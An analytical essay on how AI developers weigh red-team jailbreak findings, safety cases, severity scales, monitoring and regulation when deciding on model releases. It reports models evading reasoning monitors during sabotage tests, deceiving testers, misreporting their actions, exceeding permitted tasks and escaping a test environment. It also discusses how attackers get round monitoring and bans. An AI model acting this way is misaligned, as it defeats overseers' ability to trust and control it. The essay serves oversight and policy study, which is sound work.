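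A fixed pass mark would make that disagreement easier to settle. A company could promise, for example, not to release a model if a team with grey-box access finds a universal jailbreak within 200 hours. Outsiders could then check whether it kept its promise. But the mark would get harder to meet as testers improved, even if attackers did not, and the company could make the test easier by hiring a weaker team. The mark is useful only if the company also fixes who does the testing and what access they have.

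### The arguments for release

Companies rely on several arguments, often in combination, rather than a pass mark. The simplest is that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic could say this of Fable 5, but OpenAI could not say it of GPT-5.6. Using this as a rule for release would let a company pass by testing less. OpenAI gave its testers unusually detailed access, and it published the fact that they had found a universal jailbreak. If they had been given only a weekend and an ordinary account, they might not have found one.

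OpenAI relied partly on fixing the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. Those fixes help less if many other jailbreaks remain. Companies could estimate how many remain by comparing what different teams find. Suppose one team finds ten jailbreaks and a second team, working separately, finds eight, including two that the first team also found. The first team found a quarter of the second team's jailbreaks, so it probably found about a quarter of the total. That suggests there are about 40 jailbreaks, of which the teams found 16 and missed 24.

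Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. If some are much harder than others, both teams will tend to find the easy ones and the estimate will be too low. Still, a large overlap between the teams' findings would give some support to the claim that repairs had fixed most of the problem. The institute expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks, which is evidence against that claim.

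Another argument is that the remaining jailbreaks are too narrow or take too much effort to matter. OpenAI is less concerned about jailbreaks that work on only one hacking task because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that the effort required would rise exponentially if each exchange needed its own jailbreak.

Safeguards that miss most steps of a long attack can still stop it, but only if a single block ends the attempt. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each one. If one block ends the attack, the attacker succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. If the attacker can retry a blocked step, completing all 100 steps takes about 111 tries on average, only 11 more than with no safeguards. The case for relying on such safeguards is therefore much stronger when the company closes suspicious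 accounts quickly or when blocked attackers cannot pick up where they left off.

Companies also argue that a model adds little to the risk from models people can already use. Anthropic made this argument about the flaws described in Amazon's report on Fable 5, which weaker models could also find. The argument is sensible for judging a single finding, since blocking something freely available elsewhere mainly inconveniences honest users. It is riskier as a general rule for releases, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If each new model added 10% to the existing risk, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each company could truthfully say that its model had added little.

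When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to say so publicly and to confirm first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Those conditions limit the problem, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

The last argument is that monitoring and restricted access cover whatever the other safeguards miss. When an account reaches OpenAI's risk thresholds, automated systems and sometimes staff review it. OpenAI can then tighten the blocking, restrict access to some abilities or ban the account. If an attack took 20 sessions and monitoring had an independent 10% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching the attacker by the last session would be about 88%.

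Those odds hold only if a ban stops the attacker, but someone with several accounts or a stolen access key can continue. OpenAI also has less information when people use the model through another company's product. Such companies can send OpenAI an identifier for each user, which lets it act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

A model may also be able to evade the monitors meant to catch its own misbehaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI still released Astra, partly because other tests showed it was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions.

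### Putting the arguments into a safety case

Each of these arguments is incomplete, and a list of them doesn't show whether one covers the gaps in another. A safety case is meant to connect them. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases to show, with evidence for each step, why a system is safe enough to operate.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose red team estimates how much effort it takes to jailbreak the model's safeguards. The developer enters that estimate into an uplift model, which calculates how much the AI would increase successful misuse after some would-be attackers have given up. It then compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release, so a new jailbreak can change whether the risk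 is acceptable.

A made-up example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose 200 people a year want a model's help with a certain kind of attack. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 1.1% chance with a model that has no safeguards. Releasing the model without safeguards would add two successful attacks a year. The company has decided to accept no more than 0.05 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years.

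The red team needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak. The company estimates that 10% of the would-be attackers would keep trying that long, and that monitoring would stop half of them. The remaining ten people would each have an extra 1% chance of success, which together means 0.1 extra attacks a year, so the model fails.

Engineers then improve the safeguards, and the red team now needs 100 hours to get past them. The table shows the new result and what would happen if someone later posted a working jailbreak online. Monitoring still stops half of the people who persist.

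| Situation | Hours needed | Share who persist | Extra attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvements | 40 | 10% | 0.10 |
| After the improvements | 100 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Working jailbreak posted online | 1 | 90% | 0.90 |

The improved model passes, but only while the jailbreak stays hard to get. If the company fixed the posted jailbreak within a week, the total for that year would be about 0.047, just under the limit, but if the fix took two weeks, the total would be about 0.063 and the model would no longer pass. Whether a model passes can therefore depend on how quickly the company fixes a jailbreak, which a red team that only attacks the model before release does not measure.

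The least reliable numbers in such a calculation usually come from outside the red team. Testers can measure the 100 hours, but nobody can easily measure how many would-be attackers there are or how many would persist. If 10% of them, rather than 3%, kept going for 100 hours, the improved model would fail too. Clymer and colleagues' approach does not remove this uncertainty, but it requires the company to write its guesses down, so critics can challenge a particular number instead of the general conclusion.

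OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI wants structured safety documents before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But it acknowledges that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings complexity that engineers did not design.

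Outsiders have started to examine some of the claims on which such cases depend. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people in the company for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests do not get it to try.
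- It has not tried during staff use.
- The monitors would detect reasoning about subversion.

The claims support one another. If the fourth is false, for example, the third is worth little, because undetected attempts would look the same as no attempts. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but argued that it falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

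### How serious is a jailbreak?

A safety case needs a way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. Software security has long had a common scale for rating the severity of vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks used for hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

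Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth** is how many different attack tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain it.

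If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, a fix is unlikely soon.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that finds the flaw today is rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth even in December 2021, but assessors could still have raised its level because the flaw was so serious.

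By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably be rated CJS-0, even though the safeguards should have blocked the exploit demonstration. The scale measures what the attacker gains, so a clear failure of the safeguards can still receive the lowest severity rating.

Adding the scores also lets a low score on one axis offset a high score on another. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A universal jailbreak that gives expert-level help might score 4 for capability gain and 4 for breadth, but only 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 9. A well-known trick that gives moderate help with a few tasks might score 2, 2, 3 and 4 on the same axes, for a total of 11. Most security staff would worry more about the universal jailbreak. Assessors could correct the ranking at their discretion, but the result would then depend on judgment again.

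Because of the discoverability axis, a dangerous jailbreak that invited testers find before release can start with a low score. A jailbreak scores zero on that axis if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted tester keeps it confidential, as invited testers nearly always do. The score would rise if a criminal found the same technique or somebody leaked it.

Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but for Fable 5.1 it reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". It may have changed the wording to match its new scale. Trajectory Labs reported finding no universal jailbreak, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had found one and was avoiding the subject. Reporting on both measures would have let readers compare the two models.

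Anthropic proposed the scale mainly for deciding how quickly to respond to a jailbreak after release. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. A company could also use the scale before release, by promising not to launch a model with an unrepaired jailbreak at or above a certain level. That would come closer to a real pass mark, especially if someone outside the company scored the jailbreaks.

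### Release, restrict or hold back

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6 is the hardest to reconcile with the results of its red teaming. The company rated the model High in cybersecurity but not Critical, because the model could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself. OpenAI also argued that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so broad access would help defenders while they still had that advantage. It said Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models.

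The argument about well-protected targets does not apply to the many organisations with weak security. In the UK institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security if an attacker gave it a way in and told it what to do. The simulated networks were simpler than real ones and had no defenders.

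OpenAI says its safeguards are meant to stop small, moderately skilled groups from attacking weakly protected targets on a large scale. Universal jailbreaks would remove much of that protection, and the institute had kept finding them. The release decision therefore depended heavily on the repairs, monitoring and the judgment that helping defenders was worth the remaining risk. The red-team results alone did not support that judgment, though it may have been right.

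In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It later explained that models of this class had reached a level where they posed significant risks. With access restricted, Anthropic does not have to prove that its safeguards can withstand the whole public, but it does have to trust vetted users to behave responsibly and keep their accounts secure, which jailbreak tests do not measure.

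Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than wait for better classifiers. The company's assessments showed that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and its classifiers could not yet separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones precisely enough. Waiting would have delayed the model by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

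A classifier can recognise biology more easily than it can recognise dangerous biology. Flagging biology broadly meant that ordinary questions from students, patients and doctors went to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still did not answer professional questions in fields such as virology and toxicology.

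OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for reasons largely unrelated to jailbreaks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

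Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involved "a trade-off", and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain gave no figure for the bar in the remarks Rai quotes. Restricting the model to vetted users would not have solved this problem, because a model that exceeds its instructions can cause harm even when its user is honest.

The tests used to decide whether a model has passed can mislead, since a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that scored better in the tests tended to behave better in real use too. That supports using the tests to compare a new model with its predecessor, as OpenAI seems to have done, more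 than using them to predict how often the new model will misbehave.

OpenAI stopped a release because of alignment results, but in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the regressions in jailbreak resistance. This may be because a company can add a classifier in front of a model that is easier to jailbreak, but has fewer ways to correct a model that hides what it has done from its user.

### Review before staff use

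A decision about public release comes too late if a model can do damage inside the company. In the July incident involving Hugging Face, the models escaped from a test before anyone outside OpenAI could use the newer one. Transformer warns that a model helping to write research code could do less visible damage by sabotaging experiments or hiding inconvenient results.

OpenAI first applied stricter rules to GPT-6 Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August the company paused internal work on the model, which it thought might be Critical, until that work met stricter security controls. OpenAI then required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. After Astra passed, the company restricted its use for an initial period, then made it more widely available to employees as a coding agent.

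OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages for new models. Researchers first train and test a model in sealed environments with no live internet access. Employees may then use it for practical work, and finally the public gets access. The model needs a safety review before each new stage. The most important protections change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model because it does not yet know how well the model behaves.

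Staff use requires looser containment. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that employees can give a model access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on real-time monitoring for signs that it is getting around restrictions or sending out private data. A jailbreak test reveals little about this risk, because the user may not be trying to misuse the model.

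These rules close a gap, but they leave the company some choice over who reviews a decision. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions at these stages, with oversight by the board's committee. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. The pressure to approve a model could therefore shift earlier, to when researchers want to use it to speed up their own work.

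### What the law requires

On 2 June 2026, the US president signed an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security. Among other things, it set up a clearinghouse for government agencies to handle information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic linked the order to its promises to give the government early access and to give quick notice of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic also hopes to develop a common testing standard with the government. It described the standard as voluntary and called for regulation to make such rules binding on all leading developers.

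California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use outside evaluators, and how they review their protections before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. With each new model, they must publish a summary of the risk assessment and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

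The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce any serious risks they find. Companies can use the accompanying voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A company that signs the code agrees to define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, to go ahead only if the model meets that standard, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. It must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

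Companies now keep separate documents for these legal duties. OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, naming both the California law and the EU code. It covers models above the legal computing thresholds, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore need strong safeguards under OpenAI's own rules without falling under the legal ones.

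Neither the California law nor the EU code requires a model to withstand attack for a minimum number of hours, or forbids releasing a model after testers find a universal jailbreak. Companies write most of the standard themselves. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes written promises more meaningful, but it also gives companies a reason to word them vaguely, because a regulator could prove much more easily that a company had broken a promise that its model would withstand 200 hours of expert attack than that it had not "sufficiently" minimised a risk.
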